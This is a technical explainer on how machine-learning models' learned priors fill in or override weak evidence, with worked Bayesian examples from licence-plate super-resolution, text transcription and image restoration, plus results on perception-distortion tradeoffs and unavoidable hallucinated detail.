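# When learned priors overwrite weak evidence in model outputs

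## What does a model do when its input does not settle the answer?

Machine-learning models reconstruct blurred photographs, transcribe scanned pages and answer questions about pictures and documents. The input often contains too little information to determine the answer, but the model returns a complete one anyway, filling in the rest from regularities in its training data. The result usually looks as well founded as an answer that the input fully supports. Researchers call the filled-in content hallucination when it is realistic but false, or when nothing in the input supports it.

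A number plate on a distant car is an everyday case. The textbook chapter *Super-resolution and image priors* describes a plate two blocks from the camera that occupies eight or nine grey squares in the photograph. Between the plate and those squares lie several physical steps: the lens blurs the scene, the sensor samples it on a coarse grid, and the electronics add noise. The name for such a process, which turns the true signal into the measurement, is the forward model. In symbols,

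y = Ax + n,

where x is the sharp scene, A stands for the blurring and downsampling, n is the noise and y is the handful of grey squares.

The process can't be reversed because averaging discards information. Four neighbouring pixels with brightness 0, 0, 200 and 200 have a mean of 100, and so do four pixels of 100 each. The interactive page *Many images, one measurement* lets a visitor paint a 32-by-32-pixel picture and then redistribute the brightness within each 8-by-8 block while keeping the block's mean. This changes the painting completely without affecting the 4-by-4 measurement. The changes that leave a linear measurement the same make up its null space. An input is underdetermined when several answers fit it equally well, for example if a 3 and an 8 would both have produced the same grey squares.

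No program can choose between the 3 and the 8 from the squares alone. Infinitely many sharp pictures reproduce the squares, and nearly all of them are visual static, so a method without any prior expectations would have no basis for choosing a plate over static. *User Manual for Model-based Imaging Inverse Problem* (2025) explains that when an imaging system delivers fewer measured values than there are unknown pixels, recovering the picture is nearly impossible without prior knowledge to narrow the candidates.

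A model's prior is the probability it assigns to each possible answer before it receives a particular input. The evidence is the information in that input about the answer. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of each possible answer after taking both into account.

### Prior odds and the strength of evidence

The rule is simplest when one compares two rival answers, a and b, in the light of an input y:

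P(a | y) / P(b | y) = P(a) / P(b) × P(y | a) / P(y | b)

The posterior odds of answer a over answer b equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often a would have produced this input as b would, and it measures the strength of the evidence. When the ratio is 1, the input does not favor either answer, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

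Brazilian number plates provide a worked example. The older layout has three letters followed by four digits, while the newer Mercosur layout has three letters, a digit, a letter and two digits. The fifth character is therefore a digit on old plates and a letter on new ones. *ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition* (Laroca, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) used 3,000 test plates from a road in Curitiba, 2,400 of them in the Mercosur layout. Suppose the fifth character on a plate from that road is a smudge that a B and an 8 were equally likely to produce, and the image is too poor to show the layout. If every letter is equally common in that position on new plates, and every digit on old ones, the prior probability is 0.8/26, or about 3.1%, for B and 0.2/10, or 2%, for 8. The smudge does not change these odds, which are roughly 3 to 2 for B.

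A program that returns B will then be right about three times in five, but the letter alone will not show how close the odds were. If the smudge had favoured 8 by 4 to 1, the odds would have shifted to about 2.6 to 1 for 8.

We can write down this prior from registration rules and a count of cars, but we can't write down the probability of every possible photograph. *How many measurements are enough?* (2025) notes that the true prior is never available exactly, and that current practice uses a learned approximation instead.

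During training, a network receives many corrupted images with their clean originals, and an optimiser adjusts its parameters until its outputs are close to the originals on average. Where a corrupted image leaves the answer open, leaning towards what the originals most often contained reduces the average error, so the parameters come to reflect the frequencies in the training set without anyone specifying them. *VibrantLeaves* (2025) calls this kind of prior implicit in the parameters and hard to interpret. Other methods, which *Bridging data-driven priors via the score function for posterior sampling* (2026) reviews, train a network specifically to represent the prior and bring in the forward model separately. Their prior also comes from a collection of images and depends on what that collection contains.

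### One posterior, three possible answers

A posterior is a list of probabilities, but the user normally receives one picture or one word. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) shows how much depends on how the list is turned into a single answer. Its smallest example is a signal that can only be −1, 0 or +1. Suppose these values have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the instrument adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The reading can then be any number, and Bayes' rule uses it to give a probability for each of the three values.

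| Reading | Probability of −1 | Probability of 0 | Probability of +1 | Most probable value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.354 | 0.292 | 0.354 | −1 and +1 tie | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.197 | 0.268 | 0.535 | +1 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.099 | 0.885 | +1 | 0.87 |

At a reading of exactly 0, the value 0 fits best, since it would produce that reading about 1.65 times as often as +1 or −1 would. But each outer value began with twice the probability of 0, so each is still about 1.21 times as probable. The posterior probabilities of −1, 0 and +1 are roughly 0.35, 0.29 and 0.35. Any other reading is closer to one of the outer values and makes 0 even less probable.

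The MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate is the single most probable answer. Here it is +1 for every positive reading and −1 for every negative one. It is never 0, although one signal in five is 0. According to Blau and Michaeli, this happens whenever the natural logarithm of the ratio of the outer prior probability to the middle one exceeds 0.5. Here those probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, so the logarithm is 0.69.

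The MAP estimate is correct in about 67% of cases, and no other rule is correct more often, but it is wrong every time the signal is 0. A single reading is too weak to outweigh the prior odds of 2 to 1 against 0. A second independent reading can change that. If the two readings average 0, the likelihood ratio in favour of 0 rises to about 2.72, which outweighs the prior odds, and the MAP estimate becomes 0.

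One can report the posterior mean instead of the most probable value. The posterior mean is the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities, and it minimizes the average squared error. At a reading of 0.5 it equals 0.34, a value the signal never takes. Similarly, the average of several sharp images is seldom sharp, so the posterior mean of an underdetermined photograph tends to look blurred.

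A posterior sample is one answer drawn at random according to its probability given the reading. At a reading of 0, the draw gives 0 about 29% of the time. Over many signals, the draws contain −1, 0 and +1 in the original proportions, so the collection looks exactly right even though any one draw may be wrong. Blau and Michaeli's perception-distortion theorem shows that restoration tasks in general involve this conflict between looking right and being close to the original. Practitioners sometimes mix the aims of posterior sampling and MAP estimation. *Inverse problems with diffusion models* (2025) observes that restoration tasks often call for one plausible picture. The MAP estimate suits that purpose, whereas a posterior sampler should cover the possibilities in proportion to their probability.

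The MAP estimate can behave more strangely with images than with three numbers. Blau and Michaeli built an image from 100 tiles, each drawn at random from a set of 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blank tiles. They added noise with a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5 and computed both the posterior mean and the MAP estimate. The posterior means were blurry. The MAP estimates contained more blank tiles as the noise increased, although only one in eleven tiles in the set was blank.

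The MAP estimate can choose the blank tile over the true digit because it compares images individually. The blank has a prior probability of 1/11. The digits together have 10/11, but this is divided equally among 54,000 images, so each has a prior of only 1/59,400. The prior therefore favours the blank over any one digit image by 5,400 to 1. For a digit with 100 white pixels, coded as 1 on a background of 0, the evidence at the lowest noise level typically favours the true digit over the blank by more than 10²¹ to 1. That ratio drops to about 260 to 1 at a noise level of 3 and about 7 to 1 at 5, and neither is enough to outweigh the prior.

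The same posterior still gives a high probability that the tile holds a digit. The most probable answer therefore depends on how finely one divides the answers, and a program that compares whole images can return a blank where "some digit, unclear which" would be a better description. A posterior sample from the same noisy tile would usually be a crisp digit, and often the wrong one. None of the three reports shows how widely the posterior is spread. One could publish the spread alongside the restored image, for instance as credibility intervals, which are ranges that contain the true value with a stated probability. *Bridging data-driven priors via the score function for posterior sampling* mentions such intervals.

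### Filling a gap and overriding the evidence

An answer is prior-dominated if the model would have given much the same answer with different evidence or none. Two different situations produce such answers, and a misspelled word can show the difference. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "prbolem", which vision-language models (models that take images and text and answer in text) often transcribe as "problem".

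Suppose a page misspells "problem" and only the third and fourth letters differ from the correct spelling. If a stain covers those two letters, the likelihood ratio between the spellings is 1, because the page no longer shows which one was printed. A system that writes "problem" is then gap filling, which means it supplies from its prior what the input does not contain. If the misspelling is printed sharply, writing "problem" is an evidence override, because the system replaces what the input legibly shows with the answer it expected. Lee and colleagues draw this distinction between their own test pages, on which the altered letters are fully legible, and an earlier benchmark that blurred or covered the characters.

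When a scan is only partly legible, the best reading depends on both the prior odds and how strongly the image favours each spelling. Suppose that the prior favours "problem" by 999 to 1 and that a poor scan favours "prbolem" by 100 to 1. The posterior odds are 999 to 100 for "problem", a probability of about 91%, so a system is right to overrule the image. Suppose instead that the scan is clean and favours "prbolem" by a million to one. The posterior odds are then about 1,001 to 1 for "prbolem", and a system that writes "problem" has given the image too little weight. With this prior, the answer should change once the image favours the misspelling by more than 999 to 1.

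The output is the same seven letters in every case, so someone who sees only the transcript cannot tell whether the scan was stained, poor or clear.

Whether an override is a mistake also depends on what the user wanted to know. Church (1991) describes the program CORRECT, which took words the Unix spelling checker had rejected and ranked possible corrections. It scored each correction by multiplying the word's prior probability by the probability that someone who meant to type that word would produce the typo. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) still devote a textbook chapter to this approach, *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*. CORRECT was meant to recover the word the typist intended, and for that purpose "problem" is the right answer even when the misspelling is clearly printed.

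The aim of transcription is to reproduce what is written on the page, so the appropriate prior for "prbolem" is how often it appears in documents, which is surely more often than people intend to write it. Lee and colleagues point to legal documents, medical records and historical manuscripts as material where the literal wording may matter.

### How a prior-dominated answer goes wrong

Relying on the prior often improves the output. In *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios*, Nascimento, Lima and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 series of real plate images, each with distant and close views of the same plate. A text-recognition program read 2.2% of the distant plates without error. After a super-resolution network redrew those images, the program read 29.9% without error, compared with 85.2% for the close views. The network received no additional view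 of the plate, so the improvement came from what it had learned from other plates about characters, layouts and the way this camera degrades them.

Seven in ten license plates still had at least one character wrong. In the published examples, a W became a K and a Q became an O. When Nascimento and colleagues combined the readings from five frames of the same car, the share of plates read entirely correctly rose to 42.3%, this time with more evidence.

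An answer that rests mostly on a model's prior can go wrong because the prior does not fit the case, because the model gives the evidence too little weight, or because the output does not show that it is a guess.

A network is likely to apply a prior that does not fit when its input images differ from those it was trained on. For example, a plate reader trained only on the older Brazilian layout would read every doubtful B in fifth place as an 8. In *LPLC*, Wojcik, Lima and colleagues (2025) ran three enhancement networks, already trained by others, on plates from hundreds of roadside cameras. The best network improved the reading of 647 of the 11,027 plates and worsened 1,945. Another added characters that were not in the original images. These totals put the networks at a disadvantage because they include thousands of plates that needed no enhancement. But even among the plates that annotators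 had graded as poor, the best network improved 160 and worsened 1,069.

How much a mismatch between a model's training and its input matters depends on the evidence in the input. In *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) restored pictures of faces with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The model had been trained only on bedrooms. When the missing pixels were scattered, its result came within about one decibel of a face-trained model's on a standard measure of accuracy (32.8 against 33.8). But when a face-trained model filled in a large square cut out of pictures of churches, the filling looked like part of a face.

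Their analysis of the difference comes down to the odds form of Bayes' rule. In a simplified model with M candidate images, the probability that the posterior selects any candidate other than the best-fitting one is at most

C × M × e^(−δm),

where m is the number of measured values, δ says how much worse the runner-up fits per measured value, and C limits how strongly the prior can prefer one candidate to another. The prior enters as a fixed factor, while the evidence enters through an exponent. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels with 70% of them missing at random still supplies about 60,000 measured values, enough to swamp almost any prior. The same picture at one sixteenth of its width and height supplies 768. A large hole leaves plenty of measured values around it, but hardly any that distinguish one filling from another, so δ is close to zero and the prior decides.

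The bedroom model's prior was also partly relevant to faces. Jia and colleagues found that the resemblance between pixels falls off with distance in almost the same way in its images as in those of a face model. The bedroom model had learned the wrong objects but nearly the right local structure, which is mostly what is needed to fill scattered gaps.

Giving the evidence too little weight is a separate fault from having a bad prior, and a model can do it even when its prior is excellent. In the case of the sharply printed "prbolem", odds of 999 to 1 may accurately estimate how often the word appears in its correct form, but the model combines those odds with the evidence incorrectly. A single output does not always reveal which fault caused it. A model would also output "problem" if it had a prior of a hundred million to one for that spelling and correctly combined it with evidence of a million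 to one for "prbolem".

An answer can also mislead by looking like a reading when it is a guess, even if the model has a sensible prior and weighs it correctly against the evidence. In the competition that Laroca and colleagues organised, teams had to submit a confidence score with each plate reading. The winning system read 82.13% of the plates correctly, but its average confidence was only 6.67 percentage points higher on correct readings than on wrong ones. High accuracy does not seem to require such a small gap, since the sixth-placed system read 79.50% correctly and had a gap of 20.47 points. The competition used the gap only to break ties, so teams had little reason to widen it.

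The gap does not quite measure calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the stated things turn out true, although the organisers treat a larger gap as a sign of better calibration. A system that gave every plate a confidence of 82% would be well calibrated overall and have a gap of zero, but its scores would not help an investigator choose which plates to check. For forensic use, *Super-resolution and image priors* draws the strict conclusion that a face or plate sharpened in this way is not evidence at all, because the detail came from faces and plates in general. Wojcik and colleagues observe that the danger is greatest on plates where most characters are legible and one or two are unclear, because text-recognition models often make confident errors on them.

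## Why do sharper reconstructions contain more invented detail?

A restored image can look realistic without being accurate. A crude restoration program can often improve in both realism and accuracy at once, but Blau and Michaeli proved that there is a limit. A program already close to that limit can make its output more realistic only by increasing its average error.

### Two separate scores

Let X be the true image, Y the degraded input and X̂ the restoration. Distortion is the average difference between restoration and truth,

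E[Δ(X, X̂)],

where E stands for the average over all cases and Δ is any measure of difference that is zero for identical images and never negative. Squared error is the usual choice. Other measures compare local structure, or the features that a neural network extracts from the two images.

Perceptual quality concerns the whole collection of outputs. Blau and Michaeli start from a guessing game in which an observer sees one image, equally likely to be a real photograph or a restoration, and has to tell which it is. The best possible observer is right with probability

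½ + ½ d(p_X, p_X̂),

where p_X is the distribution of real images, p_X̂ is the distribution of restorations, and d is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

The three-valued signal from the previous section is an example. It is 0 one time in five, but its MAP estimate is never 0. An observer who calls every 0 real and everything else a restoration is right 60% of the time, which corresponds to a distance of 0.2. If the restorations are posterior samples instead, no observer can do better than chance.

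The theory also works with other divergences, which are measures that are never negative and are zero when two distributions match. The divergence's value is the perceptual index, and lower is better. The observer in this game sees neither the degraded input nor the original. A program that ignored its input and returned a random real photograph would therefore have perfect perceptual quality, although everything in its output would be invented.

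### The perception-distortion theorem

The perception-distortion function gives the best perceptual index that any method can reach at a permitted level of distortion D:

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂) subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D.

The minimum is taken over all methods that work from Y alone, including methods that add randomness. Blau and Michaeli's theorem states that P(D) never rises as D grows, whatever the divergence, and that P(D) is convex if the divergence is convex in its second argument. Convexity in the second argument means that a mixture of two collections of outputs is no further from real images than the weighted average of their two distances. Total variation and most other common divergences satisfy this condition.

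Allowing more distortion only adds methods to choose from, so the best achievable perceptual index cannot get worse. To show convexity, consider a program that uses the best method at distortion D₁ with probability λ and the best method at D₂ otherwise. Its distortion is at most λD₁ + (1 − λ)D₂. By the condition on the divergence, its perceptual index is at most λP(D₁) + (1 − λ)P(D₂). The best method at that distortion must do at least as well, so the curve never rises above a straight line between two of its points. The argument uses no property of Δ, so it holds for every distortion measure.

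Because the tradeoff between error and realism is convex, it is most severe at the two extremes. A program whose error is already close to the minimum loses a lot of realism if its error is reduced slightly further, while making outputs that are almost indistinguishable from real images slightly more realistic greatly reduces their accuracy.

The theorem alone does not prove that realism and accuracy conflict, because a flat line is also convex and never rises. They conflict only if the most accurate method's outputs have the wrong distribution, and sometimes the distribution is right. Suppose a signal is −1 or +1 with equal probability and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The MAP estimate is then the most accurate answer, and it also returns each value half the time. But if +1 has a probability of 60%, the MAP estimate returns it about 61.6% of the time, so its distribution no longer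 matches the signal's.

Blau and Michaeli prove that such matches are fragile for every distortion measure when the input leaves the answer open. If only one method minimizes the average distortion, an arbitrarily small change in the statistics of signals and inputs can destroy the match. If several methods tie, at least one produces the wrong distribution. A developer therefore cannot guarantee realistic output by minimizing a better distortion measure.

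To compare existing programs with the theory, they ran 16 super-resolution algorithms on a standard set of photographs reduced to a quarter of their width and height. They scored realism with NIQE, an automatic measure that needs no original, and distortion with six different measures. In all six plots, the corner that combines the lowest distortion with the best realism was empty, and among the algorithms near it, the more realistic ones had higher distortion. The theorem is the reason to expect part of this corner to stay empty. The plots alone can't rule out that nobody has yet built the right algorithm, and until 2016 the published ones had all clustered at the accurate but unrealistic end.

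They also trained networks to restore noisy handwritten digits, using a loss that combined squared error with a penalty for outputs that a second network could tell from real digits. As they raised the weight of the penalty, the restored digits became sharper but less accurate. One of these networks had the same squared error as the MAP estimate and far better perceptual quality, so the MAP estimate was not a good compromise between accuracy and perceptual quality.

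### Why a posterior sample doubles the squared error

For squared error, one can calculate what extra detail costs. Write m(Y) for the posterior mean. Then any method that works from Y has the error

E‖X − X̂‖² = E‖X − m(Y)‖² + E‖X̂ − m(Y)‖².

The first term, D*, is the error of the posterior mean m(Y), and no method can reduce it. The second is the average squared distance between the output and m(Y). There is no cross term because, for a given input, the true image's deviation from m(Y) averages zero and is independent of anything the program adds.

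This equation explains why sharper reconstructions contain more invented detail. The input does not determine detail that is missing from the posterior mean, and adding such detail raises the expected squared error by exactly its average squared size, however plausible it looks.

A posterior sample and the true image are independent draws from the same posterior, so on average the sample is as far from the posterior mean as the truth is. Both terms therefore equal D*, and the total is 2D*. For the three-valued signal at a reading of 0, the posterior mean has an expected squared error of 0.71 and a posterior sample has 1.42. Doubling the squared error lowers accuracy by about 3 dB on the decibel scale engineers use for images.

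Posterior samples have perfect perceptual quality, so achieving it never requires raising the mean squared error more than 3 dB above the minimum, which is a doubling. The most realistic algorithms in Blau and Michaeli's comparison came close to that limit. Their root-mean-square error was almost √2 times the lowest, so their mean squared error was nearly double.

### A Gaussian example

Sharpness can also add much less error. Suppose the signal and the noise both follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. For a reading y, the posterior is then a bell curve with mean y/2 and variance 0.5.

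| Method | Output at a reading of 2 | Variance of outputs | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, y/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Posterior mean times √2 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.586 |
| Posterior sample | random, 1 ± 0.71 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Random draw from the prior | random, 0 ± 1 | 1 | 2.0 |

The outputs of the posterior mean vary only half as much as real signals. This loss of variation corresponds to blur in a photograph. It also occurs in compression. *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (2026) points out that, for a Gaussian source, the reconstruction with the least squared error has a lower variance than the source.

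Multiplying the posterior mean by √2 restores the missing variance. The outputs then have exactly the same distribution as real signals, and their error is 17% above the minimum, compared with 100% for a posterior sample. Rescaling adds no randomness, but it exaggerates the signal by putting every value 41% further from zero than the best estimate.

How much error perfect realism adds depends on the strength of the evidence. The corresponding rescaling adds about 0.25% to the minimum error when the noise variance is 0.01, and 82% when it is 100. A posterior sample adds 100% regardless of the noise variance.

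Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the exact curve for squared error. They measured perceptual quality with the Wasserstein-2 distance, the smallest root-mean-square shift that would turn one distribution into the other. The least possible error at a perceptual index of P is

D(P) = D* + (P* − P)²,

where P* is the perceptual index of the posterior mean. Beyond P*, the error stays at D*. In the Gaussian example P* is the difference between the two standard deviations, 1 − 0.707 = 0.293. Its square is 0.086, which gives a least error of 0.586 for perfect perceptual quality. No method can therefore improve on the rescaled posterior mean if its outputs must match the distribution of real signals.

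The best methods between the two ends are weighted averages of the outputs at the ends. In the example, an equal mixture of the posterior mean and its rescaled version has an error of 0.521, so it closes half of the perceptual gap while adding only a quarter of the extra error. Freirich and colleagues tried this on photographs by averaging the outputs of EDSR, the most accurate of 12 super-resolution programs, with those of ESRGAN, which is designed for realism. The mixtures came closer to the theoretical curve than the other programs did. One of them had about the same root-mean-square error as SRGAN (18.15 against 18.09) and a better perceptual index.

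Rescaling works only where the input carries some evidence. If the input has no bearing on some component of an image, the posterior mean of that component is the same for every input, so rescaling it produces no variation. Only random detail can make the outputs vary as real images do, and it doubles the squared error for that component. For Gaussian images whose components can be treated separately, Freirich and colleagues show that posterior sampling is optimal among methods with perfect perceptual quality only if the input determines some components exactly and leaves the rest entirely open. The error therefore has to double only for components about which the input carries no evidence, and with partial evidence a method can achieve the same realism with a smaller increase.

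Later work extends the curve to other settings:

- For signals and inputs with finitely many possible values, Freirich, Weinberger and Meir (2024), in *Characterization of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Finite Channels with Arbitrary Metrics*, show that it consists of straight segments, which linear programming can find.
- *A Self-Coupling Gaussian Extremal Inequality for Information-Constrained Optimal Transport* (2026) treats reconstructions from a limited amount of transmitted information. There too, the construction has an error at perfect perceptual quality equal to an estimation error plus a squared Wasserstein distance.
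- Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026), in *Flow Map Denoisers*, trained a single network with an adjustable setting that moves its output from the posterior mean towards full realism. They prove that it follows the optimal curve exactly for Gaussian signals with equal variance in every direction. In the example above, the far end of the setting multiplies the posterior mean by √2. On photographs of faces the progression was smooth, but no such guarantee applies.
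- *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models* (2026) pursues the same control with diffusion models.

These results give average errors and do not identify the false details that a particular input permits. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) bounds the size of such details using the set of realistic images that fit the measurement.

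### From error to uncertainty

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, looked for a similar law with uncertainty in the place of error. They measured uncertainty by entropy power, which converts the entropy h of a random quantity with d components into a kind of variance:

N = e^(2h/d) / (2πe).

For a bell curve with the same variance in every direction, N equals that variance. The inherent uncertainty of a restoration problem, N(X | Y), is the entropy power of the true image once the input is known. In the Gaussian example it is 0.5. The uncertainty-perception function is the least entropy power that the error can have at a given perceptual index:

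U(P) = min N(X̂ − X | Y) subject to D(X, X̂ | Y) ≤ P.

The divergence D compares the program's outputs with the posterior separately for each input and then averages over inputs.

With no demand on perceptual quality, U(P) is at least the inherent uncertainty. At P = 0, which is how perfect perceptual quality is defined here, the output must be a posterior sample, so the error is the difference between two independent draws from the posterior. By a standard inequality, the entropy power of that difference is at least the sum of the two draws' entropy powers. U(0) is therefore at least twice the inherent uncertainty, and exactly twice if the posterior is Gaussian with the same shape for every input.

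Between these ends, Cohen and colleagues state a lower bound of η(P) × N(X | Y) for one particular divergence, the Rényi divergence of order ½, with

η(P) = 2e^(2P/d) − √((2e^(2P/d) − 1)² − 1).

This factor falls from 2 at P = 0 towards 1 as P grows. At P = 1 it is 1.70 for an image with 64 pixel values and 1.94 for one with 2,048. They conclude that the conflict is worse in higher dimensions, where a slight gain in perceptual quality can greatly increase uncertainty.

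The bound holds at both ends, but not for every method in between. One counterexample is an image with 64 pixel values whose posterior is a bell curve with variance 1 in every direction, restored by a program that returns the posterior mean half the time and a posterior sample otherwise. The program's divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. At that divergence, the formula gives a minimum entropy power of 1.74, but the program's actual entropy power is at most 1.45. The proof fails because it replaces the true image and the restoration with Gaussian variables of the same entropy, which need not satisfy the same limit on divergence.

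The formula is correct if the posterior and the outputs are both Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. It does not hold in general, and its error grows with dimension. With 2,048 pixel values, the same program has an entropy power of at most 1.42, below the formula's minimum of 1.95. The conclusion about dimension depends on this formula, so it does not hold for restoration methods in general.

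### What the uncertainty result proves

Even at P = 0, where the bound is sound, the result depends on how perceptual quality is defined. Blau and Michaeli assume an observer who sees only the output, while Cohen and colleagues assume one who also sees the degraded input, which is a reasonable model of a radiologist who has the raw scan. Under the second definition, only posterior sampling has perfect perceptual quality, so the result at P = 0 restates the factor of two in terms of entropy.

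An observer who does not see the readings cannot distinguish the outputs of the rescaled posterior mean from real signals. An observer who sees them can, because the method returns a single fixed value where the posterior is spread out, which makes its divergence infinite. The entropy power of its error is 0.5, the smallest possible, and its squared error is 0.586, well below the 1.0 that posterior sampling requires. A collection of outputs can therefore be indistinguishable from real signals without any increase in uncertainty as Cohen and colleagues measure it. Zilberstein and colleagues note that FID and KID, two standard scores for image generators, compare only the overall distributions, so these scores also ignore the input.

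Entropy power also doesn't detect constant errors. Adding 1,000 to every output leaves it unchanged. A program that returned the same photograph of a cat for every input would score the minimum, because once the input is known, only the true image is still uncertain. Every program that always gives the same output for the same input has this minimum, whether the output is accurate, exaggerated or made up. Cohen and colleagues treat higher uncertainty as more hallucination, but their measure adds only the randomness of the output to the inherent uncertainty, so a fixed wrong answer doesn't raise it.

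Tests of the theory covered fourfold super-resolution, with programs ranging from EDSR to diffusion models, and inpainting (filling in missing regions of a picture). No program combined low uncertainty with high perceptual quality. Near the boundary, modest gains in perceptual quality came with large increases in uncertainty. Uncertainty and distortion rose together. In the published inpainting examples, the programs with more realistic outputs invented more detail.

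The experiments support a link between realism and error more than they support the theorem. The three perceptual scores in the main tests are calculated without the input, unlike the divergence in the theorem. Because entropy is hard to estimate for large images, Cohen and colleagues plotted an upper bound calculated from the covariance of the errors. This bound is a geometric mean of the error variances along different directions, and mean squared error is essentially their arithmetic mean, so the two should rise together. EDSR and SRGAN always give the same output for the same input, so they should tie exactly under the theorem's definition, and the differences between such programs in the plots must come from the substitute measure. A supplementary test estimated entropy directly and found the same trend, but it covered only patches of 9 by 9 pixels.

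*CHEM* (2025) raises the more practical objection that such measures rate a whole model and do not show which parts of an image are likely to be invented. A radiologist with one scan needs to know whether a particular spot is real, and cannot tell that from a model's average score.

All these theorems concern a program that returns one image for each input, so they do not rule out publishing the spread of the posterior alongside a sharp image. In the Gaussian example, if the reading is 2, a program could show a posterior sample of 1.6 beside the statement "1 ± 0.71". The sample would be as unreliable as before, but the user would also have the most accurate estimate and its margin of error.

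Averaging enough sharp reconstructions gives nearly the accuracy of the blurred one, which is the posterior mean. If the posterior mean has an expected squared error of D, the average of k independent draws from the true posterior has an expected squared error of D*(1 + 1/k). In the Gaussian example, where D is 0.5, the error is 1.0 for one draw, 0.625 for four and 0.531 for sixteen. But a user who receives only one of sixteen sharp reconstructions cannot tell which of its details the other fifteen share.

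## Which invented details could no reconstruction method avoid?

Suppose a camera records only the average brightness of two neighbouring pixels, and it reads 5. The pixels could be (5, 5), (4, 6), (0, 10) or infinitely many other pairs, because raising one pixel and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the average. These changes, of the form (t, −t), make up the camera's null space. The feasible set of a measurement contains all realistic signals that fit it within its noise. If only (2, 8) and (8, 2) are realistic, the feasible set here has just those two members.

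The pairs (2, 8) and (8, 2) lie √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5, apart. This is the diameter of the feasible set, the largest distance between any two of its members. A program that returns (2, 8) is either exactly right or wrong in both pixels, with an error of about 8.5. A program that returns the blurred pair (5, 5) always has an error of about 4.2, half the diameter. No output has a smaller worst-case error, because any output's distances from (2, 8) and (8, 2) add up to at least the diameter, so one of them must be at least half of it.

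The blurred pair, (5, 5), is the safest answer, but it isn't realistic. If (2, 8) and (8, 2) are equally probable, it is also the posterior mean. Its squared error is 18, while guessing either realistic pair averages 36. In general, sampling from the posterior gives twice the expected squared error of the posterior mean.

### The half-diameter bound

Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues (2023), in *On the Existence of Optimal Set-Valued Decoders and Their Accuracy Bounds*, extended this reasoning to forward models in general, including non-linear ones. They define the kernel size of a problem ("kernel" is another word for null space) as the largest diameter among its feasible sets. The smallest worst-case error any method can achieve is between half the kernel size and the kernel size itself.

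The lower limit follows from the argument used for the two pixels. The upper limit holds because every member of a feasible set is within one diameter of the truth. An optimal method returns the centre of the feasible set, the point that minimises the greatest distance to any member. For three equidistant members, the centre is about 0.58 diameters from each.

These limits depend on the forward model, the noise and the set of realistic signals, so a larger network cannot lower them. *Average Kernel Sizes* (Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues, 2025) derives a corresponding limit on average error, which a developer can compute from a finite dataset before training anything. The paper applies it to fluorescence microscopy and satellite images.

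The null space also explains why a network that restores some images too accurately can invent details. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) considers networks that restore two images well although the difference between the images lies in or near the null space. The two images produce almost identical measurements but require very different outputs. The network therefore has to change its output sharply in response to a tiny change in its input, so a little noise can add or erase a detail. In one example, random noise caused an MRI network to draw a dark area that was not in the original scan. The final version of the paper (2025) proves that a method that performs too well on one image can wrongly transfer details from that image to another.

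### Detail transfer

Iagaru and colleagues turned this result into a definition of hallucination and worked out exactly when it occurs. They mainly studied programs whose outputs are realistic and consistent. An output is consistent if putting it through the forward model reproduces the measurement within the noise level.

Let x be the true image and x + d another realistic image, where d is a detail such as a cyst. A program that returns one image per measurement transfers the detail, with size η, if three things hold over a chosen set of noise patterns:

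- its output is always within η of the false image x + d;
- its output is always at least η away from the true image x;
- for at least one noise pattern, its output is exactly x + d.

If the truth is (2, 8) and the program always outputs (8, 2) for a reading of 5, it transfers the detail (6, −6). The definition also covers omissions, since d can remove a tumour as well as add one.

A consistent program can transfer only details that barely change the instrument's measurements. If the noise never exceeds ε, the noise-free measurements of the true image and the program's output both lie within ε of the reading, so they differ by at most 2ε.

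The central theorem covers details at least twice the size of η. For such a detail d, a consistent program with realistic outputs transfers d onto x if and only if it is accurate on the false image, x + d. Accurate here means that when x + d is the true image, the program reproduces it exactly for at least one of the corresponding noise patterns and within η for all of them. The same reading can come from x with some noise or from x + d with slightly different noise. The program returns the same image in both cases, so if it is right about x + d, it is wrong about x.

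A user can therefore test for hallucination without knowing the true image. The user simulates new noisy measurements of the program's output and checks whether the program returns that output again. The user must still find out whether a sufficiently different realistic image also fits the measurement.

The diameter of the feasible set limits how large a transferred detail can be. The truth and any realistic, consistent output both belong to that set, so they cannot be further apart than its diameter. Below half the diameter, Iagaru and colleagues prove that transfer is inevitable for any program with realistic outputs that meets either of these conditions:

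- it is very stable, so that noise within the permitted range moves its output by no more than η;
- it is consistent, and all its outputs for the same measurement lie within η of each other.

A consistent program that returns only one image always meets the second condition. Its output belongs to the feasible set, and at least one of the two members farthest apart is at least half the set's diameter from that output. If that member is the true image, the output contains a false detail at least that large. Adding noise to the training data, a common way to make networks more stable, therefore does not protect against this error. A program can fall outside the theorem by returning an unrealistic answer, such as (5, 5), or a wide range of answers, such as both (2, 8) and (8, 2).

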